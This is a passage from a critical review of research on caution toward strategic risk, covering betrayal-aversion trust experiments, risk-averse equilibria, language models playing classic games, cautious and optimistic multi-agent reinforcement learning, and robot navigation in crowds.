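People might dislike a risk from a partner who gains by hurting them more than an equally large risk from chance. Bohnet and Zeckhauser tested this in *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004) with 145 students in Boston. A participant could take a sure $10 or trust an anonymous partner. The partner could reward that trust, which gave them $15 each, or betray it, which gave the partner $22 and the participant $8.

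The experimenters asked each participant what share of partners would have to be trustworthy for the participant to trust one, rather than asking for a yes or no. If the true share was at least that high, the participant played. Otherwise, the participant got $10. A risk-neutral person should require a share of 2/7, or about 29%.

Two other groups of participants faced the same payoffs, but a draw of marbles from a bowl decided the result. A sealed envelope contained the probability of the good outcome. The result affected nobody else in one group, while in the other a passive second person received what the partner would have received, which controlled for generosity and envy.

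| Who decides | Average required probability | Median |
|---|---|---|
| chance, nobody else affected | 37% | 30% |
| chance, second person paid | 32% | 29% |
| the partner | 54% | 50% |

Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute the gap between 32% and 54% to "betrayal costs", a loss people feel when someone exploits their trust. A risk-neutral person would require 54% if the bad outcome felt like $4.13, and 32% if it felt like $7.65. The difference of about $3.50 is more than the $2 that a betrayed participant actually loses. The true share of trustworthy partners was 29%, so most people who required 54% gave up nothing on average by refusing to trust. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal aversion*, repeated the comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and found that required probabilities were generally higher when a person decided.

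Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, question whether these answers measure betrayal aversion. The procedure is meant to make participants' beliefs about the true share irrelevant, because each possible share amounts to a lottery with known odds and participants only say which lotteries they would accept. But participants choose their requirement before they learn the share, so they may see a single gamble with unknown odds, in which a higher requirement makes the sure $10 more likely. Someone who dislikes ambiguity, meaning unknown odds, might raise the requirement for that reason alone.

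The share was also hidden when marbles decided, so ambiguity explains the gap only if people held different beliefs about the partners than about the envelope, or felt differently about the two kinds of unknown odds. Li and colleagues tested the second possibility with 248 students in Rotterdam. Each student bet on which of three things had happened. One group bet on the letter on a hidden card, another on which snack a partner had chosen, and a third on a partner's choice in a trust game, where one of the three options was selfish. For each event and each pair of events, the researchers found the known chance of winning €15 that the student considered as good as the bet.

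If a student treats unknown odds like known ones, the average for single events and the average for pairs add up to 1, and the average for pairs is higher by 1/3. For the cards, the averages were about 0.33 and 0.60, so their sum fell short of 1 by 0.07. This shortfall is the measure of ambiguity aversion. It was 0.01 for snacks and −0.05 for the trust game, neither significantly different from zero. The students thus disliked unknown odds from a card more than unknown odds from a person, even one with a motive to betray them.

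The students were less sensitive to the odds in the trust game than with cards or snacks, treating likely and unlikely events as more alike. As a result, they preferred betting on a person when the probability of winning was low, and on chance when it was high.

This is good evidence against a general aversion to risk from other people, but weaker evidence against an aversion to betrayal. The students made side bets with a fixed prize, and some of those bets paid out when the partner was selfish. Losing such a bet differs from giving someone an advantage and then seeing them use it.

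Later evidence on betrayal aversion is mixed. Li and colleagues cite two further studies that found none, but *What you don't know won't hurt you* varied how participants' uncertainty about their partners was resolved, to isolate betrayal, and found a substantial effect. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (2025), participants trusted humans less than a machine even after controls for beliefs and attitudes to ambiguity, and both betrayal aversion and ambiguity seemed to matter. Ordinary risk aversion probably explains little of this. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) review studies in which people's measured risk attitudes did not predict whether they trusted a partner.

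If betrayal aversion exists, it applies to partners who profit from the harm they cause. A driver who pulls out by mistake gains nothing from the crash, so the results from the stag hunt and the entry game are probably a better guide to driving than those from trust games.

### Conflict games: mistakes and caution together

In games like matching pennies, where the only equilibrium is mixed, people regularly depart from the Nash probabilities. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey studied such games in 2003. One of them has these payoffs:

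| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays up | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| A plays down | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

The safe action is up for A and left for B. The table below gives the predictions of four models. The cautious players have a square-root utility of money, and the combined model adds logit choices with λ = 0.5.

| Model | A plays up | B plays left |
|---|---|---|
| risk-neutral, no mistakes | 53% | 47% |
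| risk-neutral, with mistakes | 50–53% | 46–50% |
| cautious, no mistakes | 35% | 65% |
| cautious, with mistakes | 45% | 68% |

Mistakes alone cannot move either player far from playing each action half the time. Caution alone oddly makes A play up, the safe action, less often. This is because a cautious B is willing to mix left and right only if A usually plays down, which makes left less attractive. When players also make mistakes, A's own caution affects A's choices again and leads A to play up more often.

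Goeree, Holt and Palfrey found that a model in which players make mistakes and are risk averse fitted the data from several games very well. The degree of risk aversion was stable from game to game and close to estimates from auctions and lottery choices. Mazumdar and colleagues cite this work as evidence that neither mistakes nor risk aversion is enough alone. The work supports that point, but its risk aversion comes from an ordinary utility function of money, which would also apply to a lottery. The result therefore gives no reason to add a separate term for risk from other players.

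### How much a fit within 1% shows

Mazumdar and colleagues report that risk-averse quantal response equilibria (RQE) reproduce people's average play in 13 games to within 1%. One is the game above, and the other twelve come from an experiment that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published in 2008, in which 864 students played for 200 rounds.

Average play in each of these games consists of only two numbers, the frequency of one action for each player. An RQE has four adjustable parameters, a caution τ and an imprecision ε for each player. Mazumdar and colleagues chose these separately for every game, so across the 13 games they had 52 parameters for 26 numbers. They also tried two combinations of penalty and imprecision.

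A model of risk-neutral players who make logit choices could often fit the data with two parameters per game, one for each player's imprecision. Adjusting a player's imprecision can produce any frequency of the better-paying action between one half and one, so the model fits every game in which both players take that action more than half the time. Adding caution can fit many of the remaining games by changing which action scores higher. A close fit would therefore have been likely even if people had no aversion to strategic risk.

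The exercise better serves its narrower purpose, which was to show that some of the equilibria Mazumdar and colleagues can compute quickly resemble human play. The parameters that fit the 13 games do lie in the range that guarantees fast computation. However, the strategies their algorithm found varied by about 2% over some 20 runs, so the results are less precise than they sound.

Selten and Chmura had set a harder test by allowing each theory at most one parameter value for all twelve games. When Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Goeree corrected some errors in the analysis in 2011, Nash equilibrium fitted worst, and four alternatives did about equally well. One was ordinary quantal response equilibrium, which has no risk aversion. Another, impulse balance equilibrium, treats any payoff below the most a player can guarantee with a single action as a loss, and weights losses twice as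 heavily as gains. The three alternatives other than impulse balance equilibrium fitted data from other experiments better when the researchers added loss aversion to them.

There is fair evidence that some form of caution helps explain how people play conflict games. To show that RQE describes this play well, researchers would need to estimate its parameters on some games and use them to predict play in others.

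### Language models as players

A language model is a program that produces text in response to a written prompt. Researchers can describe a game in the prompt and ask the model to choose an action, so they can run many such tests cheaply. The results depend heavily on how the prompt describes the game.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) places models in stories about AI safety that have the structure of standard games. In its versions of Chicken, both models backed down (cooperated) in 77% of cases. If the two models chose independently and were equally likely to back down, each would have done so about 88% of the time, and both would have pressed on in about 1.5% of cases. Even models that often defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always the better reply, defected less in Chicken, apparently because mutual defection there is catastrophic. In the stag hunts, models often failed to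 reach the better outcome. Models from Anthropic achieved the highest total payoffs on average, followed by those from Meta and OpenAI.

The researchers also presented the games with explicit payoffs added to the story, and then with payoffs alone. Most models played closer to Nash equilibrium as the context was removed. A caution parameter estimated from the payoff table alone might therefore poorly predict the same model's behaviour in a realistic task.

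Changing the size of the payoffs can also change how language models play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplied all the penalties in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by a constant. Mistral Large defected more often when the stakes were higher. With the smallest penalties and a prompt in Vietnamese, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread the scale and tried to maximise its penalties. In a single round of this game, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so the scale should not matter, whatever a player's attitude to risk. Repetition complicates the comparison, but these shifts look more like sensitivity to presentation than caution. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

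Some prompts used to study a model's attitude to risk also specify that attitude. The stag-hunt prompt in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) instructs the model to act as a human player and maximise its total earnings over ten rounds, a goal that gives no weight to how much the total varies. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) adds the line "You are risk averse" and counts how often the model then hunts hare. This measures whether the model can play a cautious character, which may be useful for simulating people, but it does not show how the model would act without the line.

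The measure in that study is also noisy. The study subtracts the number of stag choices from the number of hare choices, divides by the 15 total choices, and counts values beyond ±0.2 as a clear leaning. A model that chose at random, with equal probability for each option, would be classified as having a clear leaning about 30% of the time.

Comparing several games is more informative than studying one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two stag hunts. In the standard version, a risk-neutral player should hunt stag if at least 67% sure that the partner will too. In the riskier version, the threshold is 75%, so a model that responds to strategic risk should hunt stag less often. The paper reports that models from different providers and generations behaved alike in competitive games but differed in how much they cooperated.

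*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) covers every two-player, two-action game in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes, which prevents researchers from picking convenient examples. But the payoffs are ranks from 1 to 4, and averaging them assumes that the ranks are equally spaced. A model that picks the action with the best worst case could be risk-averse, or its utilities for the four outcomes could be unevenly spaced.

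Stag hunts and games of Chicken remain common tests, and *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses both to compare how readily models play safe or escalate. A model's choice of hare is as ambiguous as a person's. The model may predict that its partner will hunt hare, may penalise uncertain payoffs whatever causes the uncertainty, or may be reproducing text about stag hunts from its training data. The method of Bruttel and colleagues could separate the first two explanations, and unfamiliar payoffs and stories would help test for the third. Until such tests exist for current models, a high rate of safe choices is weak evidence that a model responds specifically to risk from other players.

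### From a few euros to a crash

Experiments with random assignment can identify causes. Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that participants required a higher probability of a good outcome when another person, rather than a draw from a bowl of marbles, determined the result. Chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain this. Data from roads or markets rarely allow such a clean comparison.

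The stakes are small, however, and participants do not lose their own money. In the experiment by Bruttel and colleagues, the average participant earned €21.80 and the lowest earner received €6.60. Heinemann and colleagues cite evidence that people become more risk-averse as payoffs grow, and they expected their own participants to accept less risk at higher stakes.

A caution parameter estimated at these stakes can give absurd results at larger ones. Heinemann and colleagues calculate that a person with constant absolute risk aversion who values the experiment's lottery at €7.50 has a coefficient of 0.092 per euro, which is τ in the entropic measure. At this τ, a coin toss for €1,000 or nothing is worth €7.53, and so is a coin toss for €1 million or nothing. The same person would pay €950 to avoid a 1% chance of losing €1,000.

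## Training experiments with learning agents

Human subjects bring their own attitudes to risk to an experiment, but a designer can set a computer program's attitude and then run thousands of games to see what it learns. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. A program starts with a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. It plays one full game, called an episode, and then raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward. When several programs learn at once, each one's reward depends on policies that are still changing, so an action that fails early in training because the partner is inexperienced might work later. Researchers test the trained agents with their training partners and sometimes also in cross-play, with partners they didn't train with, where caution about other agents ought to help most.

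### A population of drivers

A driving simulation allows far too many policies to list in a payoff table. Slumbers and colleagues, whose results appeared in 2023, used a population method called Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and co-authors had introduced in 2017. It works in rounds:

1. Start with a population of one random policy.
2. Let the policies in the population play each other, and record their average rewards in a table.
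3. Solve the table as an ordinary game whose actions are the policies. The solution gives each policy a probability.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities, add it to the population, and return to step 2.

The usual version looks for a Nash equilibrium in step 3 and trains for average reward in step 4. Slumbers and colleagues looked for a mean-variance equilibrium in step 3 and also penalised variance in step 4. For the training penalty, they replaced each reward g with

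g − λg² + 2λgy,

where y is the average reward per step and λ is the weight on variance. This penalises all variation from step to step, whether another driver, chance or the agent's own driving causes it. Only step 3 singles out strategic risk.

In the simulation, two learning cars approach each other on a two-lane road, each with three slow cars ahead of it. A car earns 2 points for arriving and 0.2 for each step at a good speed, and loses 2 for a crash and 0.1 for coming very close to another car. After seven rounds of PSRO, the researchers ran 50 test episodes.

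| Training method | Crashes | Arrivals | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| latest policy only (self-play) | 38.5 | 11.5 | 0.97 |
| PSRO, all policies equally likely | 42.0 | 8.0 | −0.69 |
| PSRO, trembling-hand equilibrium | 41.5 | 8.5 | 0.34 |
| PSRO, quantal response equilibrium | 43.0 | 7.0 | 1.60 |
| PSRO, Nash equilibrium | 39.5 | 10.5 | 0.85 |
| PSRO, mean-variance equilibrium | 5.5 | 46.0 | 4.36 |

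The mean-variance cars waited behind the slow traffic until the oncoming lane was clear and then overtook. The Nash cars pulled out at once and usually crashed.

The published counts contain an error, because the mean-variance cars' crashes and arrivals add up to 51.5 in only 50 episodes. The paper describes five training runs, but an average of five whole numbers can't end in .5, and the averages and spreads fit two runs much better. Still, a counting error this small would not eliminate the sevenfold difference.

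### Were the other drivers playing Nash equilibria?

A larger doubt is what the gap means, because the Nash cars crashed in 79% of episodes, while risk-neutral drivers in the overtaking game crash in about 5% of encounters in the mixed equilibrium and never in the pure ones.

The simulation has different rewards, but only extreme ones would make so many crashes an equilibrium. Suppose each driver independently chooses whether to pull out, and they crash whenever both do. A crash rate of 79% then means that each pulls out 89% of the time. Drivers are willing to randomise at that rate only if pulling out on a clear road gains them eight times as much as a crash loses them. In the simulation, crashing instead of arriving loses 4 points, which is what 20 steps at a good speed earn. The gain would have to be worth 160 such steps. (The simulation isn't exactly this game, since a car that pulls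 out can also hit one that stayed in lane.)

More likely, the Nash cars never reached an equilibrium of the driving game. PSRO finds an equilibrium among the policies in its population, and seven rounds produce only a few policies. Slumbers and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to converge in practice, and that their trembling-hand and quantal response baselines are probably only approximations.

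The training penalty also gave the mean-variance cars surprisingly little extra incentive to avoid a crash. With the researchers' λ of 0.5 and an average reward of 0.1 per step, a crash loses 4.2 points, arriving earns 0.2, and a step at a good speed still earns 0.2. The difference between crashing and arriving is now worth 22 good steps, compared with 20 before. That is a small change compared with the fall in crashes from 79% to 11%. Perhaps the altered rewards made the game easier to learn, or the mean-variance solution in step 3 supplied better opponents to practise against.

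A researcher could check whether the trained Nash population had reached equilibrium by training a new risk-neutral driver against it. If the new driver earned much more reward than the existing ones, the population was not in equilibrium. Without such a test, the experiment is good evidence that this cautious method can learn to drive safely where several risk-neutral methods failed, but weak evidence that Nash equilibrium itself leads to crashes.

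### Hunters who gather plants

Slumbers and colleagues also built a stag hunt on a five-by-five grid, with two players, two plants and a stag that moves towards the nearer player at every step. A player earns 2 points for a plant. If the players reach the stag together, they earn 5 each, but a player who meets it alone loses 2.

All five baselines learned to hunt the stag. On average, the Nash players caught 28.11 stags, gathered 1.09 plants and suffered 4.42 gorings, while the mean-variance players caught 0.48 stags, gathered 19.87 plants and suffered 5.65 gorings. With these rewards, the stag hunters earned at least four times as many points as the mean-variance players.

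The gathering players had chosen the equilibrium considered safe in theory, but the stag gored them more often than it gored four of the five baselines. A hunter who chooses hare in the two-by-two stag hunt faces no risk, but on the grid the stag also chases players who gather.

Their caution did help them with unfamiliar partners. The researchers put the two populations together for 1,000 test episodes. The Nash players kept hunting the stag while their partners kept gathering plants, so the stag gored the Nash players many times and the gatherers stayed comparatively safe.

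It is less clear that distrust of the partner led the gatherers to the plants in the first place, because the variance penalty used in training also reduces the value of unusually high rewards, such as the one for a shared stag. With the λ of 0.15 used here and an average reward still close to zero, the penalty reduces the 5 points for a shared stag to 1.25 and the 2 points for a plant to 1.4. A player would then prefer a plant even with a partner who never fails. The stag becomes worth more than the plant only once the average reward exceeds about 0.17 per step.

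Other early methods applied a risk measure without an equilibrium concept. RMIX, which Wei Qiu and co-authors published in 2021, trains cooperating agents to maximise conditional value at risk, the average of their worst results, while each acts on its own. In the same year, Gao and co-authors used adversaries to reduce the variance of trading programs' results. Slumbers and colleagues wanted to compare equilibrium concepts, so they did not compare their method with these. A bad result lowers conditional value at risk whether a teammate or chance caused it, so success with such a measure wouldn't show that agents need a separate term for strategic risk.

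### Practising with a hostile stand-in

Qu and colleagues developed a method that does single out the partner. They started from independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), in which each agent learns separately and changes its policy only a little at a time. Their version, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), gives each agent an adversary that takes the partner's place during training. With two agents, A and B, one round goes as follows:

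1. A plays with its adversary, which acts in B's role.
2. A changes its policy to earn more in that company.
3. The adversary changes its policy to make A earn less, but pays a penalty for acting differently from the real B.
4. B does the same with an adversary of its own.

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler penalty from the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE), so a larger caution parameter τ gives the adversary more freedom. During training, A and B never play each other and influence each other only through this penalty. The designer discards the adversaries after training.

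Without the penalty, an adversary in a cooperative game can make the team fail by standing still, and an agent learns nothing about teamwork from such a partner. Qu and colleagues report that earlier adversarial methods were often unstable and produced overly cautious agents. The penalty keeps the adversary close to B, so its mistakes are ones that B might plausibly make.

The experiments compared SRPO with IPPO in three games, giving both the same amount of training. The simplest game is set in a small kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share 1 point when either picks up an onion and 10 points when either puts one in the pot. A cook loses 0.2 points for moving and 2 points for bumping into the other.

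In all 30 training runs, IPPO produced a pair in which one cook worked and the other stood still. Each pair did reasonably well together but had trouble in cross-play, when the cooks were matched with new partners. If chance decides which position the idle cook fills, about a quarter of new pairings put two idle cooks together, and nobody delivers any onions. With SRPO at τ = 10, both cooks learned to work. They scored higher than the IPPO pairs with their training partners and lost almost nothing with new ones. When the researchers lowered τ far enough, the idle cooks returned.

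In Tag, two chasers share a point whenever one of them catches a runner. SRPO's caution made its chasers score slightly lower than IPPO's in training, but it also made them more reliable with unfamiliar agents. With a new teammate or a new runner, IPPO's scores fell sharply, while SRPO's barely changed. Tag doesn't penalize effort, so a chaser that has learned to leave the work to its teammate gains nothing by it.

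Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. Teams that train together tend to develop private codes that outsiders don't understand. Qu and colleagues used a reduced version with three colours and three ranks. Both SRPO's and IPPO's scores fell in cross-play, but SRPO's fell less, with two players and with four. An adversary that stays close to the partner's policy probably uses much the same code, so practising with it doesn't force an agent to learn a more universal one.

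The Hanabi agents used τ = 0.01, a thousandth of the value in the other two games. In the kitchen game, SRPO did better than IPPO over a wide range of τ, so τ does not have to be set exactly. But a designer would have little idea which value to try first in a new game.

Forkel and Foerster had found that more random behaviour during training helps prepare agents for unfamiliar agents in Hanabi. Qu and colleagues found that this alone was not enough in the kitchen or in Tag. They did not compare SRPO with its most obvious competitors, which are methods that train an agent against a large and varied set of partners.

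### Two language models and a mathematics problem

Qu and colleagues also applied SRPO to small language models that debate school mathematics problems. Each model first answers alone. In each of two further rounds, it reads both models' previous answers and revises its own. The researchers trained four Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, then paired models of different sizes trained with the same method. A pair got credit for a problem only if both models answered correctly.

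| Pair, by billions of parameters | SRPO | IPPO | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 62.2% | 60.5% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 68.6% | 65.1% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 and 4 | 87.3% | 84.6% | 2.7 |
| 0.6 and 3 | 61.6% | 57.3% | 4.3 |
| 0.6 and 4 | 84.8% | 71.1% | 13.7 |
| 3 and 4 | 73.2% | 70.9% | 2.3 |

The paper reports these as relative gains of 19% for the best pair and 3% to 8% for the others. SRPO scored higher in all six comparisons, but one pair accounts for nearly half of the total improvement. The problems come from GSM8K, a public benchmark. If the researchers used its standard test set of 1,319 problems, each difference has a standard error of 1.4 to 1.9 points, not counting variation between training runs, so the smallest gains could easily be noise.

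A model can also raise joint accuracy by deferring to a better partner. The smallest SRPO model answered only 40.5% of problems correctly when paired with an untrained Llama model with a billion parameters. With the largest Qwen model, it answered at least 87.3% correctly, so it must often have adopted its partner's answer.

The test with the untrained Llama model is therefore more informative, because the partner was often wrong and only the trained model's answer counted. SRPO raised accuracy by 2.7, 8.4, 8.0 and 1.6 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Accuracy before the debate was about the same under both methods, so SRPO did not make the models better at mathematics on their own. With their training partners, the SRPO models ended up slightly less accurate than the IPPO models. They seem to have learned when to ignore a partner, which is roughly what training with a misleading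 one should teach.

### Solving a small game at every step

SRPO is not guaranteed to reach an RQE, but Gonzales and colleagues designed an algorithm that is, under strong assumptions. It represents each combination of situation and actions as a list of numbers, such as positions and distances, and predicts future payoffs as a weighted sum of them. After each batch of episodes, it re-estimates the weights, working backwards from the last step. It adds a bonus for combinations it has rarely tried, so the agents explore. At every step, the agents play the RQE of the small game that the predicted payoffs define.

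The guarantee concerns how much any player could have gained by switching to another strategy, judged by the player's own cautious objective. Added up over K episodes, this gain grows at most in proportion to

B√(K d³ H³),

plus terms for errors in estimating risk and solving the small games. Here B is the largest possible value of an episode, d is the length of the list of numbers and H is the number of steps. Because the total grows with the square root of K, the average gain per episode shrinks towards a level set by those errors. The number of possible situations doesn't appear in the formula, which is the main attraction in large games.

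It doesn't explain the results of the experiments, though. A player can never gain more than B in an episode, or KB in total, so the formula gives a tighter limit only once K exceeds d³H³. In the researchers' stag hunt, d is 200 and H is 75, so this would require more than three trillion episodes, ignoring constants, whereas they trained for 5,000.

The experiments compare cautious agents with two alternatives that use the same learning method. One plays a Nash equilibrium at each step, and the other plays a risk-neutral quantal response equilibrium. In the stag hunt, agents walk around a grid, pick up a stag or a hare, and then meet to settle the payoffs. Two stags earn 4 each and two hares earn 2 each. If the choices differ, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. With these payoffs neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, since a hunter loses 2 by leaving either one, although Gonzales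 and colleagues describe the hare equilibrium as risk-dominant. Instead, the map favours hares by placing them near the starting points and the stags in the far corners.

The most cautious agents settled on hares and earned a team total of about 20 points per episode, while the least cautious hunted stags and earned about 60. The paper defines τ so that players become risk-neutral as it approaches zero, but its discussion of the experiments treats a low τ as more cautious. The agents with a low τ chose hares and the risk-neutral agents did not, so the experiments probably use the inverse of the τ in the definition.

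To test robustness, the researchers replaced some of the partner's actions with a fixed one, such as moving in a set direction. The hare hunters kept nearly all of their score, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs. But these results are shares of each pair's original score, and a stag pair that keeps 40% of 60 points has 24, which is still more than a hare pair that keeps all of its 20.

The evidence for caution is stronger in a version of *Overcooked*, because the cautious agents did not start from a lower score there. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for soup, and deliver it on a plate. With their training partners, all the cautious agents did about as well as the risk-neutral quantal agents, while the Nash agents learned more slowly and scored less. When 30% of the partner's actions went wrong, moderately cautious agents kept between 60% and 80% of their score. The Nash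 agents, the risk-neutral quantal agents, and the least cautious agents kept less than 40%. Since the risk-neutral quantal agents also choose imperfectly, this suggests that caution, rather than imprecision alone, made the difference.

Gonzales and colleagues also paired cautious cooks with Nash cooks they had not trained with, and the cautious cook often earned two or three times as much reward as its partner. This result is harder to interpret. Both cooks receive the same reward for a delivery, so the difference must come from the smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as filling the pot. The cautious cooks evidently did more of these steps, but the comparison doesn't show whether the pair made more soup. The evidence may also be weaker than it looks, because the paper mentions five training runs in one caption but only one in the appendix.

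Yizhou Zhang and Eric Mazumdar extended this line of work in 2025 with a learning method for games that have no final step.

### The case for optimism

Many researchers who train cooperative agents worry instead that their agents are too cautious, even without any penalty for risk, and need a push towards the more rewarding equilibrium.

The problem comes from learning at the same time as a partner. In the stag hunt from the theory sections, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0. Early in training, both hunters choose roughly at random, so hunting stag averages only 2. Each learner therefore shifts towards hare, which makes stag even less rewarding for the other. By the time both stop experimenting, they have settled permanently on hare. Researchers call this effect relative overgeneralisation, and in this game it leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

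One remedy is for agents to respond less to bad results than to good ones. In hysteretic Q-learning, which Laëtitia Matignon and co-authors proposed in 2007, an agent adjusts its estimate of each action's value quickly after a good result and slowly after a bad one. Suppose a hunter moves its estimate 10% of the way towards a better result but only 1% towards a worse one. Against a partner who chooses at random, its estimate for stag settles at around 3.64 instead of 2, so it prefers stag to hare. Lenient learning, from about the same time, ignores many of the bad results early in training.

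*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives such rules a common mathematical basis. It replaces the imagined adversary with an imagined helper, who changes the agents' behaviour to raise the reward but incurs a penalty for departing from their actual behaviour. With the Kullback-Leibler penalty, this is the entropic measure with a negative caution parameter, so a sufficiently optimistic hunter prefers stag even if the partner decides by coin toss.

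If no agent randomises, the penalty prevents the helper from changing anything. Zhang and colleagues prove that, among deterministic policies, the possible end points of their learning rule are exactly the Nash equilibria. Optimism therefore affects which equilibrium the agents reach but doesn't create new ones.

The experiments support the idea in principle more than they show a practical gain. In the first, two agents move around a ring of four positions. They score highest if both stand at position 2, but lose 10 points if one of them strays to a neighbouring position. Standing together at position 4 scores less, but mistakes there are penalised less. Risk-neutral learners mostly ended up at position 4 and optimistic ones at position 2. In the second, two agents hold a table and try to keep a ball in the middle. Over ten runs, the best optimistic version averaged 169.2 points, hysteretic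 Q-learning 167.9 and ordinary Q-learning 167.1. The optimistic version's lead over each of the other two methods is only about 1.5 standard errors, so the differences could be due to chance.

Another approach assumes that partners will cooperate. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deals with "no-conflict" games, where the same outcome is best for every player, so an agent can learn as if the others will do their part to reach it. In the stag hunt, such an agent would value stag at 4 from the start. The paper reports that the method earned higher rewards than seven leading algorithms and reached the best equilibrium in a range of small games.

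### When caution helps and when optimism does

The two approaches make different assumptions about why a partner fails. An agent should discount failures that happen only because the partner is still experimenting, but take them seriously if the partner will still be unreliable after training. A designer has good reason to choose optimism when training two warehouse robots that will only ever be used together, but not when a robot will work with partners it hasn't trained with.

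Whether the agents' interests conflict also matters. If each driver in the overtaking game learned as if the other would help them reach their own best outcome, both would pull out and crash. *Pareto Actor-Critic* avoids this problem by excluding games with such conflicts.

Optimistic learning can also overvalue an action when chance causes some of its failures. If half of all stag hunts fail because of the weather, the hysteretic hunter still values stag at 3.64, although the average payoff from stag cannot exceed 2 even with a perfectly reliable partner. The hunter learns only from the payoff, which does not show whether the weather or the partner caused a failure. The version of the method that Zhang and colleagues use to learn from experience assumes an environment without chance events, which avoids the problem but rules out most real applications. An optimistic agent, like a cautious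 one, needs to treat strategic and environmental risk separately.

Even when agents share goals, caution doesn't always lead to the poorer equilibrium. It raised scores in Qu and colleagues' kitchen game because the cooks' efforts are substitutes, but lowered them in the stag hunt because the hunters' choices are complements.

None of these experiments combined the approaches, but a designer might use optimism to find the rewarding equilibrium and then have the agents practise with a mildly hostile stand-in. In theory, moderately cautious hunters keep hunting stag together once both are reliable.

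### Limits of simulated tests

Crash rates in a simulation depend on numbers the designer made up. In the driving experiment, the penalty for a crash equaled the reward for ten steps at a good speed, a ratio that does not estimate the harm of a real crash. The slow cars never changed speed or lane, and the only other driver came from the same training program. The results are useful for comparing training methods under those conditions, but not for predicting crash rates on real roads.

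Small tests also provide little evidence about rare events, which are the main reason for caution about other agents. The mean-variance cars crashed in 11% of episodes, a rate that would be unacceptable on real roads. Even a method with no crashes in 50 episodes could have a true crash rate of nearly 6%. A researcher would need about 30,000 encounters without a crash to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 ends in one.

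The partners in cross-play were unfamiliar but not very different, since in the kitchen, Tag and Hanabi they came from other runs of the same two training methods. No experiment described here paired a trained agent with a person. People make mistakes that programs don't, and random or fixed actions imitate those mistakes only crudely.

Finally, the partners stopped learning before the cross-play tests began. In theory, a driver who always gives way does badly once others learn this and take advantage. That requires partners who adapt over time, so an agent can look safe and successful in such a test but still be easy to exploit.

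## Observation of roads and financial markets

Pedestrians and traders keep learning, unlike the partners in the training experiments, so researchers can use roads and markets to observe whether people exploit a cautious agent and what happens when many cautious agents react to each other. But they don't set these agents' attitude to risk, which usually changes along with many other things.

### Robots that freeze

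A robot that guards against every possible move of the people around it may be unable to move at all. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. Suppose a person walks towards a robot down the middle of a corridor three metres wide, and the robot assumes they could drift up to half a metre to either side each second. After three seconds the person could be anywhere across the corridor, so no path past them is certain to be clear. The robot either makes a drastic detour or stops, as the car does when it follows a security strategy in the pedestrian game.

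Predicting people's movements more precisely is not enough to get a robot through a dense crowd, as Trautman (2013) shows in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly would find no gap in a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder. People in such a row usually move apart for someone coming the other way, but the robot's planner treats their paths as fixed, and so handles a strategic risk as if it were an environmental one. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the argument and concludes that robots in dense crowds need a model of how people and robots jointly avoid collisions.

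Trautman's own model starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot, then makes combinations of paths less likely if they bring two of them close together. For each pair and each moment, it multiplies the probability of the combination by

1 − αe^(−d/2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. If α is 1, a collision has probability zero, while paths that stay far apart keep nearly all of their original probability. The robot finds the most likely combination, takes the next step of its own path in it, and then recalculates. In the most likely combination people often make a little room, so the robot keeps going.

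In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested robot planners with and without cooperation in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. A robot about the size of a human torso, wearing a sun hat so that people would notice it, had to travel six metres through the crowd. Over 488 runs, a planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the most developed cooperative planner. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

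The cautious planner was thus the more dangerous one, partly because evasive manoeuvres carry their own risks. In one run, the robot hit a wall while making way for people. The comparison is unusually good evidence for a field study because the planners were tested in the same cafeteria. However, about 300 of the roughly 800 attempted runs are missing, which could bias the comparison if one planner caused more of them than another. An operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably made people more careful around it.

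### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

The cafeteria robot relied on people making room, but people who learn that a machine will always make room for them may stop making room for it. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossing the road as a game of Chicken between a pedestrian and a car. Most pedestrians give way today because they can't be sure that the driver will. A driverless car that avoids risk will stop, so in the model pedestrians can step out "with impunity". The car is then in the same position as the lone cautious driver in the overtaking game.

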